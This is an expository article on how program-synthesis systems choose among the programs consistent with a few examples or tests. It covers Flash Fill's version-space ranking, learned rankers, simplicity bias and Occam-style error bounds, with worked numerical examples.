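# Which program a learner picks when tests underdetermine the intended behaviour

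## Examples, tests and the programs they leave open

In programming by example, a user supplies a few inputs, each with the output it should produce, and a system builds a program from those pairs. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, describe a typical user as someone who knows exactly how a spreadsheet column of names should look after reformatting but cannot write the pattern-matching code to do it. Software developers do much the same when they give a code model (a language model that writes programs) a short request and a few tests. A test in this sense is an executable example that runs the program on a given input and checks that it returns the expected output.

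Someone who specifies a program with examples or tests shows only a small part of the behaviour they have in mind. The learner, meaning whatever system turns the examples into a program, has to supply the rest. Two or three examples cover two or three inputs, while the finished program may run on thousands of others. A great many programs agree on the examples but give different outputs on those other inputs.

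The *intended program* is the program whose behaviour the user wants on all relevant inputs, tested or not. A *consistent program* gives the required output on every example or test supplied. Every learner searches within some language, which may be as broad as Python or as narrow as a few string operations, and the *version space* is the set of all consistent programs in that language. The term goes back to Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977), which describes keeping track of every rule compatible with the data and removing rules as new cases contradict them. *Underdetermination* occurs when consistent programs disagree on untested inputs. A *held-out test* is hidden from the learner and used to check the program's behaviour beyond the visible tests.

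### Two tests, three programs

Suppose a user wants a function that squares whole numbers and supplies the tests f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 9. The function x² passes both. So does 5x − 6, since 10 − 6 = 4 and 15 − 6 = 9, and so does a lookup table that returns 4 for 2, 9 for 3, and 0 for everything else.

| Input | x² | 5x − 6 | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 (tested) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
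| 3 (tested) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 | 0 |

The difference between x² and 5x − 6 factors as (x − 2)(x − 3), which is zero only at 2 and 3, so these two programs agree only on the tested inputs. The lookup table also matches x² at 0. A held-out test on input 0 would catch 5x − 6 but not the lookup table, while a test on input 4 would catch both. Input 4 is a distinguishing input for every pair of these programs, meaning that no two give the same output on it.

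How bad a wrong program is depends on which inputs matter. Chan and Cotterell define a program's error as the probability that it disagrees with the intended program on an input drawn from a given distribution. If the user's inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, all equally likely, the lookup table is wrong on 8 of the 11 and 5x − 6 is wrong on 9. By this measure the table is slightly better, though hardly anyone would choose it. If the user's inputs were always 2 or 3, all three programs would do equally well.

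A third test, f(4) = 16, rules out 5x − 6 and this table, but the table passes again with one more row. The function x² + c(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) also passes all three tests for any number c, because the added term is zero at every tested input. The same construction works for any finite set of tests, so there are always infinitely many programs that pass the tests but differ on other inputs.

Held-out tests have the same limit, though they are more likely to catch a wrong program. A program that is wrong on a fraction ε of the relevant inputs passes m randomly drawn tests with probability (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on 5% of them passes 20 tests about 36% of the time. No general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on all inputs, a result that Chan and Cotterell take from the logician Henry Rice.

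What the tests leave open depends on the language, though. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (Kudasov, 2026) uses nearly the same example: the pairs 2→4, 3→9 and 4→16, in a tiny language that builds expressions from x, 0 and 1 using only addition and multiplication. Kudasov remarks that a handful of examples underdetermines the target. That is true in general, but in this language the first two tests are enough. Every expression computes a polynomial with non-negative whole coefficients, and only four of those give 4 at x = 2: the constant 4, x + 2, 2x and x². At x = 3 they give 4, 5, 6 and 9, so only x² passes both tests. The line 5x − 6 needs a negative number and the lookup table needs a way to treat inputs case by case, and the language has neither. The language's designer therefore made the choice before the user typed anything, and a user who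 wanted 5x − 6 could never get it.

The programs left in the version space all compute x², written in different ways such as x·x and x·(x·1). This variation is harmless because underdetermination concerns differences in behaviour, and two expressions that always return the same outputs are the same program for the user's purposes. Kudasov counts several thousand expressions up to a modest depth of nesting, but only a few dozen different sets of outputs on the example inputs.

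### Counting what the tests leave open

When the set of possible inputs is finite, we can count exactly how many functions fit the tests. A function of n Boolean arguments has 2^n possible inputs. If its output is also Boolean, each input can map to true or false, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. Each distinct test fixes the output for one input. After k distinct tests, 2^n − k outputs remain free, so 2^(2^n − k) functions are still consistent with the tests. With n = 4, there are 16 inputs and 65,536 functions. Ten distinct tests cover 10 of the 16 inputs and still leave 2^6 = 64 functions.

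Whichever ten inputs the user tests, 64 functions remain. On each untested input, 32 of them return true and 32 return false, so a vote among them ties. Fifteen tests still leave two functions, which disagree on the one remaining input. The sixteenth test leaves only one function, but by then the user has specified the output for every input.

The section *7.6 Limitations* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates the "no-free-lunch" theorem by counting the functions that fit a training set. For any training set and any two predictors, the first predictor beats the second on unseen inputs for exactly as many of these functions as the second beats the first, even if the second guesses at random. Adding a realistic amount of data does not solve the problem. *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, by Domingos, gives the example of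 learning a Boolean function of 100 variables from a million examples. The outputs for the other 2^100 − 10^6 inputs are unknown, and without further information there is no way to predict them better than by flipping a coin.

The theorem averages over all functions as if each were equally likely, but the functions people want are a very unrepresentative sample, so the theorem is consistent with the fact that people and machines learn from examples. Domingos notes that quite general assumptions, such as that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, are often enough to do very well. The count establishes only that tests alone cannot select among the functions that pass them, so these assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the tests.

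Researchers call that extra ingredient *inductive bias*. Mitchell defined bias in 1980, in a passage that Gordon and desJardins quote, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. A learner needs bias, because without it the learner could only repeat its examples. Gordon and desJardins divide biases into representational and procedural ones. Kudasov's tiny language has a representational bias, because it limits what the learner can express. A rule such as "try short programs first and return the first that passes" is procedural. Kudasov reports that systems for programming by example typically return the first consistent program they find, and leave the user to add examples if the result is wrong.

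Probabilities give a third way of writing a bias down. A *prior* is the probability a learner gives each program before it sees the examples. In Chan and Cotterell's formulation, which is Bayes' rule for programs that always return the same output for the same input, the learner sets the probability of every inconsistent program to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one:

p(f | examples) = p(f) / (total prior probability of all consistent programs), for each consistent f.

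Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner initially assigns a probability of 6% to x², 3% to 5x − 6 and 1% to the lookup table, and that the two tests eliminate every other program. The three probabilities rise to 60%, 30% and 10%, but the ratios between them stay the same. A learner that treats examples purely as constraints can only use them to rule programs out, so the remaining programs keep their original order.

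A bias that makes a learner better at some functions makes it worse at others. In *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, Dietterich (1989) used a counting argument to bound the number of concepts that a learner can reliably acquire from m examples. He also tested three learning algorithms, including a neural network, on concepts over three Boolean variables, of which there are only 256, and each performed very poorly. Choosing a bias therefore means guessing which programs users are likely to want.

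### Failures that have other causes

When tests underdetermine the intended behaviour, the user sees only that the learner returned a program that does the wrong thing. Several other faults produce the same symptom but need different fixes.

One fault is a wrong test. If the user who wants squares mistakenly types f(3) = 8, x² is no longer consistent with the tests, while 4x − 4 and 2^x both are. A better way of choosing among consistent programs would not help, because the intended program is not one of them. Another fault is a conflict between the tests and the request. If a user asks for a function that doubles its input but supplies the tests f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 9, no program can satisfy both the request and the tests. The learner has to disregard either the request or the second test, and it can't use the first test to decide, because that test fits both doubling and squaring.

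The learner may also fail to find any consistent program. Sometimes the language doesn't contain one. If it contains only straight lines, for example, no program passes the tests f(2) = 4, f(3) = 9 and f(4) = 16, so the version space is empty. In other cases a consistent program exists but is too deep for the search to reach, because the number of expressions grows exponentially with their depth. Kudasov observes that simple enumerate-and-test methods work on toy problems but fail on realistic ones.

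Experiments on code models need some care to tell these faults apart. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) start from requests with two valid readings, such as "Remove duplicates from a list". For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], a program that keeps the order of first appearance returns [3, 1, 2], and one that sorts returns [1, 2, 3]. The researchers gave a model the same request and inputs twice, changing only the expected outputs, and then ran each resulting program on fresh inputs. In a separate experiment, they used wrong outputs, which the correct program for the task must fail. They also stated each rule in words to see whether the model could program it at all.

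In that last control, where the description stated the rules, the older DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B followed the second rule of each pair in only 43.3% of cases, so some of its trouble with tests comes from being unable to implement the rule. Two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, followed both rules every time in the control but often failed when only the tests conveyed the rule, so a lack of programming skill cannot explain those failures.

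### From LISP to code models

In principle, a user can avoid underdetermination by specifying everything. Gulwani and Jain, in *Programming by Examples*, give sorting as the standard exercise, where the output must contain the same items as the input and must be in order. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both conditions. The survey by Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, traces this approach to research in the 1960s and 1970s that extracted programs from logical proofs. The main drawback is that a complete specification is often as hard to write as the code. Some still pursue the approach. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a language in which the programmer writes only specifications and a language model writes the code and the proofs. Each specification must be provably unambiguous, which leaves the model no freedom over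 behaviour, though the cost is currently high. Most people cannot use this approach, since Gulwani and Jain put the share of computer users who cannot program at 99%.

Programming by example instead accepted incomplete information and tried to guess the intended program. Its early systems produced functions in LISP, a programming language built around lists. *Synthesis of LISP Functions from Examples* (Hardy, 1975) described a system that took a single input-output pair and inferred the function "obviously" intended. The quotation marks are Hardy's, and they matter because many functions fit a single pair. *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples* (Shaw and colleagues, 1975) described a system that also worked from single pairs. *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* (Summers, 1977) was more systematic. Its system, THESYS, derived the computation behind each example, then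 the conditions for branching, then a recurrence relation from which it could write a recursive program.

In programming by demonstration, a related tradition, the learner sees the user's steps as well as the results. Smith completed the first such system in 1975 and recalls it in *Pygmalion*. Steps carry more information than results do. Maulsby and Turransky's *A Programming by Demonstration Chronology* lists a 1983 proof by Dana Angluin and C. H. Smith that a learner can acquire some concepts from demonstrations that it cannot identify from input-output pairs alone. It also lists TED, a 1983 system that inferred text edits from examples, and Eager, which in 1990 automated repetitive tasks in the Macintosh program HyperCard. Mass use came with Flash Fill, which Microsoft released in Excel 2013. The user retypes a name or two in the new format, say from "FirstName LastName" to "LastName,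 FirstName", and the software completes the column. Flash Fill ranks the programs consistent with the examples and returns the best-scoring one. Other systems leave the user to resolve the ambiguity. *ValiAssist* (2026), a paper on feedback for programming students, cites Wrangler and SUGILITE, which rely on previews and confirmations.

Code models changed the language that the learner searches. Flash Fill works in a domain-specific language, a small programming language built for one kind of task, so it never ranks programs which that language cannot express. A code model writes Python or another general-purpose language, which can express x², 5x − 6 and the lookup table. It produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole program text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Chan and Cotterell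 use this as a prior, although two texts with identical behaviour can have quite different probabilities. The user can also add a request in words, and "square the number" rules out 5x − 6 more easily than any test. Still, Chan and Cotterell find that a code model that answers in one shot offers few guarantees of selecting the intended program among the consistent ones. It can also special-case, writing code that handles the tested inputs separately, as the lookup table does.

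## Ranking the programs that fit the examples

Flash Fill's domain-specific language excludes most programs before the user types anything. Its *ranking function*, a rule that scores the programs consistent with the examples, then picks one of them.

### The language excludes most programs

Gulwani (2011) presented the language behind Flash Fill in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*. Its programs build strings using conditionals, loops and limited forms of regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A much smaller version, which Gulwani and Jain use as an illustration, has three operations: copy the part of the input between two positions, insert a constant string, and join pieces end to end. A position is either a number or a description such as "just before the first space". A program can turn "evan chang" into "evanchang@cs.colorado.edu"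 by joining the text before the space, the text after it and the constant "@cs.colorado.edu". This version has no arithmetic, so it cannot add up the digits in a cell.

Designers want a language to cover as many tasks as possible, but every addition also lets in more wrong programs. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on tools that work in rounds. In each round, the tool proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and an oracle either accepts it or returns a new example on which it fails. The oracle in this study checked the program against a formal specification. In each of the 180 test problems, the tool had to find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true every time a loop repeats. The researchers ran five tools with six languages and allowed 30 minutes per attempt. The most limited language could only test whether numbers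 were equal, while the broadest allowed arbitrary integer arithmetic.

Richer languages let the tools solve some new problems, but also made every tool fail on problems it had solved with a simpler language. Adding multiplication by a constant, for instance, made the solver CVC4 fail on 21 such problems.

Part of the trouble is that a richer language takes longer to search. To separate this from overfitting, Padhi and colleagues counted the rounds that one tool, LoopInvGen, needed. Searching a larger space should by itself take more time but no more rounds. That was the pattern in 67% of the cases where a richer language slowed the tool down. In another 27%, the number of rounds also rose, which means that the tool kept proposing wrong programs that fit the examples. On one problem, it needed 19 rounds with a language of simple comparisons and 88 with full integer arithmetic. With a language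 of intermediate power, it took 57 rounds to reach the same answer as with full arithmetic.

The paper defines the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in the language that fit the examples but violate the specification. Enlarging the language cannot lower this number, because every wrong program that fitted before is still there. A language that expresses only one function requires no examples, while a language that expresses every function on a finite set of inputs can require an example for each input, as the count of Boolean functions showed.

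Which program a learner chooses depends on the order in which it considers the candidates, so having more wrong candidates does not force it to choose a wrong one. The remedies in the paper change that order. One remedy runs several copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different language, and returns the first solution that any copy finds. The tools then tended to fail less often as the richest permitted language grew. Another remedy needs less computation because it uses a single copy, which works through combinations of language and program size, starting with those that contain the fewest programs. It estimates that number as the count of building blocks raised to the power of the program's size. Among programs of equal size, it therefore tries those in the simpler language first. For example, programs of size 3 in a language with 5 blocks (5³ = 125) come before programs of size 3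 in a language with 10 blocks (10³ = 1,000), but after programs of size 2 in the bigger language (10² = 100).

In these experiments, the oracle caught wrong candidates, and the tool needed an extra round for each. A spreadsheet user has no oracle, so a wrong program's output goes into the column unchecked.

### Storing millions of programs in one structure

Even a restricted language leaves a huge number of consistent programs. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes an Excel user who wanted to put "Mr." before each name in a column and gave one example, "Roger" → "Mr. Roger". Flash Fill finds more than 10 million programs that fit. The "M" has to be a constant, since "Roger" contains no m. The "r" in "Mr." could be a constant or a letter copied from "Roger", and the language has over a thousand ways to describe that letter's position.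 It has over ten thousand ways to copy the whole name.

A *version space algebra* stores a set of programs that fit the examples without listing each one. It saves space by letting programs share parts. For example, an expression that copies a piece of text needs a description of where the text starts and another of where it ends. If 100 descriptions of the start and 100 descriptions of the end fit the example, they can be combined into 10,000 expressions, but the system stores only two lists of 100 descriptions.

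Programs that join pieces of text need a different kind of sharing. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, so it has ten positions, counting both ends. The system draws an arrow from each position to every later one, making 45 arrows, and attaches to each arrow every expression that produces the text between its two positions. A route from the first position to the last is one way of cutting the output into pieces. There are 2⁸ = 256 routes, because each of the eight gaps between characters can be cut or left uncut. Choosing one expression for each arrow along a route gives a complete program. When a second example arrives, the system can intersect the structures for the two examples to keep only the programs that fit both.

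Flash Fill's ranking function follows the same levels, scoring first pairs of start and end positions, then the expressions on each arrow, then whole routes. It passes the best candidate from each level to the next. It finds the best route with dynamic programming, much like the standard algorithm for finding the shortest path on a map.

In this invented example, a route's score is the sum of its arrows' scores. The system can produce "Mr. " as one constant that scores 5, or as "M", a copied "r" and ". ", which score 1 each and 3 in total. It keeps the constant and discards the other route. Copying "Roger" then adds 6, for a total of 11. Whatever follows "Mr. " would add the same amount to either beginning, so the system never has to build the programs that start with the lower-scoring one.

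This shortcut restricts what the ranking function can measure, because the system must be able to update a route's score one piece at a time. That works for the number of pieces, or for the sum, product, maximum or minimum of the arrow scores. Some useful features are harder to compute this way. For example, whether a comma marks both ends of a copied piece depends on the start and the end together, but the system stores them in separate lists. Singh and Gulwani handle such features by adding to the lists the few properties of the other end that each feature needs.

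### Hand-written rules and learned ranking

The simplest ranking functions are rules that a designer writes by hand. Gulwani and Jain give two that work across many kinds of task: prefer small expressions, and prefer expressions with fewer constants, since constants do not adapt to new inputs. Early Flash Fill used hand-written rules of this type, which favoured programs with fewer joined pieces, simpler patterns, and positions described by a pattern rather than a fixed number.

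Rules like these soon conflict. In "Mr. Roger", the right program treats the single letter "r" as a constant. Another Excel user in Singh and Gulwani wanted "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser", which requires copying the "M" from the input. A rule that treats short pieces as constants works for the first task but fails on the second. A third user wanted the city from "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". Both the third alphabetic word and the text between the commas give "Cambridge", but for an address in Los Angeles the word-based program returns "Los".

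Singh and Gulwani therefore learned the ranking from past tasks. They describe each program by numerical features g₁, …, gₘ and give it the score

f(program) = w₀ + w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ,

where the weights w come from training. The features record, among other things, whether a piece is a constant, how long it is in absolute terms and relative to the whole output, whether its neighbours are constants, whether its case changes, and how often its pattern occurs in practice. The "r" in "Mr." is one character out of nine and sits between two constants, which counts in favour of a constant. The "M" in "M.Sipser" is a capital that keeps its case, and "first capital letter" is a common pattern, which counts in favour of copying.

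Each training task came with several examples, so nobody had to label programs by hand. A program that fitted one example counted as correct if it also fitted all the others, and as incorrect if it didn't. These labels are reliable only if each task's examples exclude every wrong program, so underdetermination could still make some of them wrong.

The training objective is unusual. A search engine tries to put all relevant pages above all irrelevant ones, but a spreadsheet user needs only one correct program, and any correct program will do. For each example, the training procedure therefore compares just two numbers:

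loss = sum over examples of sign(highest score of any incorrect program − highest score of any correct program).

An example adds 1 to the loss if an incorrect program ranks first and subtracts 1 if a correct one does. The ranking of the remaining millions of programs doesn't affect the loss. Since the sign and the maximum are not smooth functions, the researchers replaced them with smooth approximations, then used gradient descent to adjust the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution, so they ran it 1,000 times from random starting points.

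A test of learned ranking used 175 tasks from Excel's product team and help forums, with five examples per task. Learned ranking needed 1.48 examples on average, compared with 4.17 for the hand-written rules. The true average for the hand-written rules may be higher, because 72 tasks used up all five examples. In one split with 123 test tasks, learned ranking found a correct program from a single example in 91 tasks, while the hand-written rules did so in none. Learned ranking added about 20 milliseconds per task.

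A score of zero from one example suggests that the rules were a weak baseline. The shortest program that fits a single example is often a constant, which returns the same output for every row. Gulwani and Jain found that choosing the shortest program worked for 2.4% of tasks with one example and 77.5% with two. *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time* (Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues, 2019) discarded these constants, and the shortest remaining program was right for 37% of tasks with one example. The two studies used different sets of tasks, but the constants probably account for much of the gap.

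Natarajan and colleagues also moved ranking into the search. They worked with PROSE, a Microsoft library that grew out of Flash Fill and breaks each task into smaller ones. To get from "New York" to "NY", it looks for programs that produce "N" and programs that produce "Y", then joins them. It keeps only the top-ranked candidates for each part, because listing every consistent program can take hours. If the ranking drops a necessary part early, the search may never recover it. But the training data has correctness labels only for finished programs. The researchers therefore counted a part as correct if it appeared in at least one correct program. They also retrained the ranker several times on programs that its previous version had produced.

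Training used 100 tasks, and testing used 640 others. The table gives the share of test tasks for which the top-ranked program was correct.

| Ranking | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22% | 60% |
| Shortest program | 37% | 69% |
| Fewer and shorter constants | 38% | 60% |
| Both rules combined | 44% | 72% |
| Learned, trained on whole programs | 63% | 78% |
| Learned, trained on parts as well | 67% | 83% |
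| Microsoft's hand-tuned ranking | 72% | 85% |

The best ranking, shown in the last row, was written by hand, which complicates the case for learning. But experts had spent about two years tuning it, on the test tasks as well as the training tasks, so its figures probably overstate how well it would do on new tasks. The learned ranking came close with 100 tasks and no such tuning by experts. A hand-written ranking with two simple rules did far worse than either.

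### Judging programs by their outputs

The features so far mostly describe what a program looks like and how it relates to the examples. Ellis and Gulwani (2017), in *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, added features that describe what the program does. A user typically gives outputs for one or two rows of a spreadsheet, but the system can run each candidate program on the inputs in all the other rows before it chooses.

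In an example adapted from Ellis and Gulwani, some entries in a column of product codes lack a closing bracket. The user corrects the first row, and two simple programs fit that example. One appends "]" to the input. The other copies the input up to the end of its first number and then appends "]".

| Input | Append "]" | Copy through first number, add "]" |
|---|---|---|
| `[INV-20417` (example) | `[INV-20417]` | `[INV-20417]` |
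| `[INV-20418` | `[INV-20418]` | `[INV-20418]` |
| `[INV-311]` | `[INV-311]]` | `[INV-311]` |

A rule that favours short programs selects the appending program because it is shorter. That program is wrong on the third row, where it adds a second bracket to an entry that already had one. Natarajan and colleagues report that a rule favouring fewer constants also fails on a nearly identical task.

To detect such oddities, Ellis and Gulwani have the system summarise each program's outputs with as few text patterns as it can. A single pattern, "[INV-" followed by digits and "]", covers all three outputs of the copying program. The appending program needs another pattern for the double bracket. More patterns count against a program, as do empty outputs and outputs that never vary.

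Another feature measures how typical the user's example is, using the logarithm of the number of other outputs that share its pattern. Two other outputs share it with the copying program, which gives log 2 ≈ 0.69, but only one does with the appending program, which gives log 1 = 0. Training determines each feature's weight. The system then adds up the probabilities of all candidate programs that produce the same outputs on every row, and returns the most probable set of outputs.

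A learner can use outputs to distinguish programs whose code is almost the same. Suppose a user wants the year from each bibliographic entry and gives the example "Missing page numbers, 1993" → "1993". "Extract the first number" and "extract the last number" both fit, and their code differs in a single value. On the next row, "64-67, 1995", they return 64 and 1995, and only 1995 looks like the user's example. The last-number program also fails on a later row, "1992 (1-27)", where it returns 27.

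Some errors are visible in how a program computes its output. In one test, PROSE received the example "Rebecca" → "Dr. Rebecca" and turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver" because its program copied the "r" of "Dr." from the first letter of the name. This is the "Mr. Roger" problem, and a ranker that learned from program structure made the same mistake. Ellis and Gulwani noticed that the faulty program reads the first letter twice, once for the title and once as part of the name. Programs that people want seldom copy overlapping parts of the input, so penalizing overlap was enough to fix the error.

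The evaluation covered 447 string tasks and 488 tasks of extracting fields from text. On string tasks outside the training set, ranking by program structure alone gave correct outputs 57.9% of the time, ranking by outputs alone 66.5%, and ranking by all the features 83.5%. PROSE's hand-tuned ranking scored 76.4% on the same tasks, which its designers had used to tune it. On text extraction, ranking by outputs alone scored 68.2%, and adding structure raised this only to 69.2%. PROSE scored 65.8%.

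These figures measure selection from a list that already contains a correct program, because the researchers gave each task enough examples to put one among PROSE's top 1,000. One example was enough for 91% of the string tasks. The method is also slower, since listing 1,000 string programs took about 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.4 seconds for just the top one. And when the user has no further rows to run the programs on, their outputs provide no new information.

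### Users whose intent is unusual

A learned ranking reflects what past users wanted. Two people who give the same example on the same data get the same program, even if they want different things. If nine in ten users who give a certain example want one date format and the tenth wants another, a ranker that always returns the common format is right 90% of the time. Average accuracy figures like those above don't show that users who want the rare format start with the wrong program every time.

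A ranker's default choice can be wrong even for ordinary requests. One of Natarajan and colleagues' rankers learned to favour rounding towards zero over rounding to the nearest value. Both methods gave correct results in many of the training tasks, so those tasks underdetermined the rounding rule. Given the example 112 → 110, the ranker selected rounding down to a multiple of ten, which would have turned 117 into 110 when the user wanted 120.

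Output features also have a weakness, because some users want one output to differ from the rest. One task in the same paper converts timestamps to the form "Nov 2015" but returns "Not a date." for a row that contains random characters. A ranker that penalises such differences would give the intended program a lower score.

The usual reply is that one more example can overturn the ranking. The ranking function only orders programs that are consistent with the examples, so an example that contradicts a program removes it, however high its score. Adding 117 → 120 rules out rounding towards zero, and the ranker then finds the right program from two examples. A user who wanted the double bracket could also get it by adding an example. The accuracy figures generally support this reply. The learned ranker that Gulwani and Jain tested put a correct program first for 69.2% of tasks with one example,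 91.4% with two, 96.5% with three and 98.6% with four.

A second example helps only if it rules out one of the candidate programs. Adding 11112 → 11110 would change nothing, because both kinds of rounding produce it. The user must also notice the error, which may be hundreds of rows down, and no number of examples will help if the language cannot express the intended program. Microsoft also did not treat a second example as a trivial request. According to Ellis and Gulwani, the company refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from a single example.

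Retraining the ranker can spare users from making the same correction repeatedly. Natarajan and colleagues made ten copies of a few training tasks that call for rounding to the nearest value, retrained the ranker, and got the right program from the single example 112 → 110. Gulwani and Jain suggest learning separate weights for each user or organisation, so that a European office, for example, gets European date formats by default. This works for people whose preferences consistently differ from the majority's, but someone with a single odd task still has to find the row that went wrong and correct it.

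## Preferring the simplest program

Several of the ranking rules above favour short programs. This *simplicity bias*, a tendency to choose consistent programs with short descriptions, also has a mathematical defence that needs no data about past users. Computer scientists call the principle Occam's razor.

### Description length

The *description length* of a program is the number of bits it takes to write the program in some fixed language. By convention, no program's code may be the beginning of another's, so a machine reading the bits can tell where each program ends. This convention ensures that if each program of L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L), the weights sum to at most one. Short programs are therefore scarce. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2^k programs can have k bits or fewer, so there are at most about a thousand programs of up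 to ten bits and about a million of up to 20.

These weights can serve as a prior, p(f) = 2^(−L). Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a program of 200 bits is 1,024 times as probable as one of 210. A minimum description length learner returns the shortest consistent program, which is the most probable consistent program under this prior.

The prior gives each short program more weight than each long one, but long programs can still have substantial total weight because there are more of them. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) calculates these weights for a toy language with five instructions. A program with one instruction takes 6 bits and has 32 times the weight of a program with three. But there are five programs with one instruction and 125 with three, so the two groups have similar total weights,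 about 0.08 and 0.06 respectively.

The idea goes back to *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, in which Solomonoff (1964) tried to predict how a long sequence of symbols continues. He gave each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the programs that output it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If the machine's input comes from coin flips, the chance that they spell out a particular 200-bit program is 2^(−200), and a behaviour that many short programs produce gets the sum of their chances. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend the theory as a general account of inductive reasoning.

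No computer can calculate these probabilities exactly, because it would have to determine which programs eventually produce an output. In a 2009 abstract in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff maintained that this does not prevent practical use.

### The Occam bound

Under Solomonoff's prior, shorter programs are more likely. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth defended preferring short hypotheses without assuming this. In *Occam's razor* (1987), they proved that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the data is also an efficient method for learning to predict. Chan and Cotterell state a version for programs, whose proof takes four steps.

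1. Fix the language before seeing any tests, and with it the prior p(f) of every program.
2. Draw N tests independently from the inputs that matter. A program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of those inputs passes all N with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN).
3. Give each program its own error limit, ε(f) = (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N, where δ is the risk of failure that the user accepts. Putting this limit into e^(−εN) gives δ·p(f). A program whose error exceeds its limit therefore passes with probability at most δ·p(f).
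4. Add these probabilities up over all programs. The priors sum to at most one, so the chance that any program over its limit passes is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every program that passes all N tests satisfies

error(f) ≤ (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

For a 200-bit program, ln(1/p(f)) is 200 × ln 2, or about 138.6. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. If the program passes 1,000 random tests, its error is at most (138.6 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 0.14. Lowering this limit to 0.05 takes about 2,830 tests.

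By the same reasoning, restricting the language can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Without further assumptions, a million examples were far too few to learn Domingos's Boolean function of 100 variables. If the learner knows that the function is a conjunction, such as "x₃ is true and x₇ is false", there are 3^100 possibilities, because each variable can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent. If each conjunction has the same prior, ln(1/p(f)) is about 110, and about 2,260 random examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

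A lookup table gets no such guarantee. If each entry takes 20 bits, a table for 1,000 tests is 20,000 bits long and the bound on its error is 13.9, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. More tests do not help, because the table grows with them, and the bound stays above 1 for any table that uses more than about 1.44 bits per test. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, by Kearns and Vazirani, rules out such growth in its definition of a short enough hypothesis, whose length may grow at most in proportion to m^β, where m is the number of examples and β is below 1. As β approaches 1, the number of examples that the proof requires grows without limit.

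### When the lookup table is shorter

With few tests, the shortest program consistent with them can be a lookup table of their answers. Suppose the general program is 200 bits long and each table entry takes 20 bits. With three tests, the table is 60 bits long. With ten, the two programs are the same length, and with more than ten, the general program is shorter.

| Tests | Length of lookup table | Shorter program | Bound for general program | Bound for lookup table |
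|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 bits | Lookup table | 47.2 | 14.9 |
| 11 | 220 bits | General program | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| 150 | 3,000 bits | General program | 0.94 | 13.9 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 bits | General program | 0.14 | 13.9 |

If the learner applies the prior exactly, its preference switches abruptly from the table to the general program. At nine tests, the table is 20 bits shorter than the general program, which makes it about a million times as probable. At eleven tests, the general program is about a million times as probable as the table.

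The bound doesn't support either choice at that point. It first drops below 1 for the general program at 142 tests. Between 11 and 141 tests, a learner that prefers short programs picks the right one in this example, but the theorem doesn't explain why this works. Users of programming by example rarely supply even ten examples, and with ten random tests the bound is informative only for programs of ten bits or fewer. In practice, then, the case for preferring simple programs given few examples depends mostly on a premise like Solomonoff's, that the programs people want tend to be short in the language being used.

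Designers can shift the switching point by weighting table entries more heavily, which is one effect of ranking rules that penalise constants. A pure table is the extreme case, and a program can also combine general rules with a few stored cases. Suppose a user wants to reformat dates and return "Not a date." for any junk entry, and a general condition for recognising junk takes 50 bits. If the tests include no junk, the shortest program leaves the condition out. With one or two junk entries, it stores them as separate cases, which takes 20 or 40 bits, and mishandles all other junk. With three, separate cases would take 60 bits, so the shortest program uses the general condition.

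A mistyped test has a similar effect, because a program that passes every test must store the typo as an exception. A learner that allows for mistakes in the tests can accept a much shorter program that fails one of them. In a companion to his earlier paper on Occam's razor, Sterkenburg argues that a learner must trade some fit for simplicity in this way if its performance on the data is to be a reliable guide to its performance elsewhere.

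### Is simplicity doing the work?

In his note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the theorem but denies that it has much to do with simplicity. As a counterexample, he numbers all possible classification rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of tests. Most of these rules are enormously long, but there are few of them, so if one passes all the tests, its error is probably small, for the same reason as before.

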